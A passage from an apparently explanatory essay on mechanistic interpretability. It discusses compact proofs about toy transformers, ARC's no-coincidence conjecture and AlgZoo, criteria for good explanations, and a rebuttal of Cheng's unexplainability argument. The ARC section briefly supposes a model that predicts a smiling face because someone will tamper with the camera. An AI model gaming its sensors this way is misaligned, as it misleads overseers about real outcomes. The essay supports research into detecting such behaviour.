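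The trick in the last two rows shows how understanding can improve a guarantee with almost no extra work. Suppose a network's margin of safety is the sum of two effects that both depend on the largest number. For one largest number, the first effect is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. For another, the first is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The margin is always at least 9, but someone who takes the worst case of each effect separately gets 0 and −1, and can guarantee only −1. A researcher who knows that the second effect depends on little besides the largest number can move its average for each largest number into the first effect, leaving only the deviation from that average in the second. The worst cases are then 10 and −1, which gives the correct guarantee of 9.

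Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem to both require and provide more understanding. However, their shortest proofs simplify the networks in ways that are not quite accurate. Some replace the full table of attention scores with its dominant pattern, in which attention depends only on a number's size. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the rest of the table is not zero. Proofs that made this simplification tended to give better guarantees for networks in which the pattern was more dominant. So the quality of the guarantee from a proof of a given length is some evidence of how faithful the explanation is.

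Small errors cause the most trouble for this method. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 effects of size 0.01. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all point the same way and add up to 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, even an AI system that is better at finding proofs won't find a short one.

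These were toy networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that nobody yet knew how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

### Checking without finding

The Alignment Research Center divides its problem into three tasks: formally defining what counts as an explanation, finding one for a given behaviour, and checking whether an instance of the behaviour happened for the reason the explanation gives. For example, a model might predict that a smiling face will appear on a camera either because it predicts that a person will stand in front of the camera or because it predicts that someone will tamper with it. A good explanation of the first mechanism should let a program distinguish the two cases.

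When the Center set out this plan, it regarded finding explanations as the main risk. It hoped to search for an explanation during training. But an explanation can be longer than the rules of the system it explains. The Game of Life, in which simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off, takes perhaps 200 bits to describe, whereas explaining one of its regularities might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. Still, a formal test of explanations would give the search a well-defined goal.

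The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a precise version of the hope that easy-to-check explanations exist. It starts from mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were threes, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

The Center applies this idea to reversible logic circuits, which turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let $P(C)$ be the property that the circuit $C$ never turns an input ending in $n$ zeros into an output ending in $n$ zeros. For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The probability that none does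 is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$.

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is always a reason that a computer can check quickly. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time program $V$ that receives a circuit $C$ and a hint $\pi$, such that:

- if $P(C)$ is true, some hint of polynomial length makes $V$ accept;
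- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no hint makes $V$ accept.

Choosing this odd-looking property prevents $V$ from succeeding by testing the circuit on a few inputs. For $n = 100$, only about one suitable input in $10^{30}$ would reveal that an ordinary circuit lacks the property, so tests would almost never distinguish it from a circuit that has the property.

The 99% matters too, because if $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. For example, if the network that checks 43,000 3-SAT conditions always outputs 0, there may be no short evidence that a checker could use to confirm this. The conjecture avoids this difficulty by allowing $V$ to wrongly accept some circuits, provided that they are rare among random ones.

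The conjecture could be true without anyone being able to find the hints. The Center also concedes that a hint might satisfy $V$ without describing the circuit's structure in any natural sense. Trained networks are not reversible circuits, though they have a surprising property of their own, which is that they make far better predictions than networks with random weights. The Center says a refutation of the conjecture might make it lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense.

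### Competing with a sample of test runs

The Alignment Research Center has since adopted a more practical measure of whether an explanation is worth using. In its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, an explanation of a network's performance is an estimate of its accuracy derived from its weights. *AlgZoo* compares this estimate with one obtained by spending the same amount of computation on test runs. If the test runs give a better estimate, the explanation does not yet justify the computation it uses.

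Their smallest example is a network with ten weights that identifies the smaller of two numbers. It is wrong on about one input in 13,000. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the network follows a simple formula. It is always right in four of them. In the other two, it multiplies the numbers by factors that differ by at most about one part in 2,048 before comparing them, so it is wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. A few calculations give the error rate, whereas measuring it with test runs would have required tens of thousands of inputs.

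This success didn't last as the networks grew. The researchers roughly matched the efficiency of test runs for a network with 32 weights, but not for one with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what five of its 16 inner units do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand that was 99% accurate. They couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in the handmade one, though, so they had explained a good way to do the task but not how the trained network does it.

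Later in 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reported that an algorithm can estimate the average output of perceptrons with random weights more efficiently than test runs can. Trained networks are harder because their weights have structure, which somebody has to describe to the algorithm. The Center did not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understood.

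Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no feasible study of the finished network would explain how it works. The Center therefore plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms. If this works, checking an explanation may require a record of the network's training as well as its weights.

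Checking and using an explanation may be worth the effort, even when developers can test the model, because the explanation could reveal a risk before a failure occurs. If a model fails catastrophically once in a billion conversations, a million tests will probably not trigger a failure.

### One virtue among several

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the qualities that philosophers of science value in explanations and apply them to interpretability. Even tiny networks can have thousands of competing explanations, and they want a way to choose between them. To count as mechanistic, an explanation has to concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes step by step and make testable predictions. Beyond that, they think the most important virtues are simplicity, successful predictions about new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation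 is hard to vary if any small change to it would lose more in accuracy than it gained in simplicity.

The trace meets all the conditions for a mechanistic explanation and is perfectly accurate, but it lacks the three most important virtues. It isn't simple, it predicts nothing new, and changing one weight slightly would usually make no difference to the output.

Tractability is not on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list. Simplicity comes closest, and they measure it by the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it. None of these reflects how long the explanation takes to use. For example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training completely determine the weights of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games. That is a very short description of a large network,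 but anyone who wanted to predict a move from it would have to repeat the whole training. When they discuss compact proofs, Ayonrinde and Jaburi do treat the amount of computation as a measure of simplicity, but an explanation can be short and still require a lot of computation.

They also regard their virtues as signs that an explanation is true. This is harder to defend for ease of use. A network that does well on new inputs must have exploited some regularity, so there is reason to expect a fairly short account of its behaviour to exist, but this gives little support to any particular one. Ease of use is better seen as a practical virtue, which researchers can trade against others depending on their purpose. Someone who wants to nudge a model's tone needs much less detail than someone who has to certify it for use in a hospital.

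### Whether the valuable part can be explained

A requirement that people be able to use explanations cannot succeed if networks are beyond human understanding. The strong form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for either form or define the class of systems, but they consider the weak form necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed.

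One suggestion is that the length of an understandable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights. Explanations that meet this condition can still differ greatly in length. For a model with 70 billion weights, an explanation whose length was the square root of the number of weights would have about 265,000 symbols, roughly as many as a short novel. If the length were the number of weights to the power of 0.9, the explanation would have almost six billion symbols, and reading it at 1,000 symbols a minute would take about eleven years without a break.

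Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for the opposite view. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a language model could be fully explained, some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on all inputs.
2. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from specialists.
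3. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. So no set of human-readable rules captures everything a language model can do, and its valuable abilities are the ones that rules leave out.

The argument depends on what "human-readable" means. If it means that a person can read each rule, the third premise is false. The program that runs a language model already consists of explicit, readable rules for multiplying and adding stored numbers, and together they are exactly as capable as the model. If it means that the whole set is short enough for a person to read, the premise needs evidence that no short set of rules could match the model. The history of expert systems shows only that specialists could not state enough rules from memory. Researchers might still extract better ones by measuring a network.

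Cheng also argues that human concepts are discrete while networks are continuous, so translating a network into human concepts always loses something. But a digital computer stores each number in a network using a fixed number of bits, so an exact description is possible, and the difficulty is its length.

Even if no readable set of rules covered everything a network does, the rules might still cover its valuable abilities. For example, a two-step rule explains how the transformers in Gross and colleagues' experiment almost always find the largest of four numbers, which is a useful ability.

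Cheng raises two objections to having AI systems do the explaining. The first is that a model could not explain itself, because Gödel proved that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself. But Gödel's theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove, and a program can print a complete copy of its own code. The second is that if a larger model explained a smaller one, somebody would then have to explain the larger model. That isn't necessary if people can check the explanation without knowing how the larger model found it.

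Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. This can be true in general only if "simpler" refers to the length of the model's shortest possible description, not its number of weights. The network with the hidden clique, for example, has many units but only copies its input, so a short explanation can describe it perfectly. Read this way, the theorem limits how short a perfect explanation can be, but it doesn't show how often a shorter one fails or whether the failures matter.

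### What a limit on cost would exclude

A strict limit on length would reject some true explanations. A network that stores a million coin tosses has no short explanation, so a one-page limit would leave it with none. Real models store huge numbers of unrelated facts, and a complete account of what they store would have to list them.

A preference for explanations that are easy to check and use can also favour false ones. The easiest account of the Center's ten-weight network is that it outputs which number is smaller, and this is wrong about one time in 13,000. That is good enough for most purposes but useless for working out when the network fails, because the errors come from the slight mismatch between two factors that the account omits.

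Measuring the work needed to answer each question, instead of the length of the whole explanation, avoids part of this problem. A telephone directory with a million names is long, but a reader can find any name in about 20 steps by repeatedly halving the pages left to search. The list of coin tosses is just as easy to consult.

How hard an explanation is to use depends on the question. For the network that checks 43,000 3-SAT conditions, the list of conditions is a complete and accurate explanation. A reader can use it to quickly work out the output for any given input, but it may not help at all in finding out whether any input makes the network output 1.
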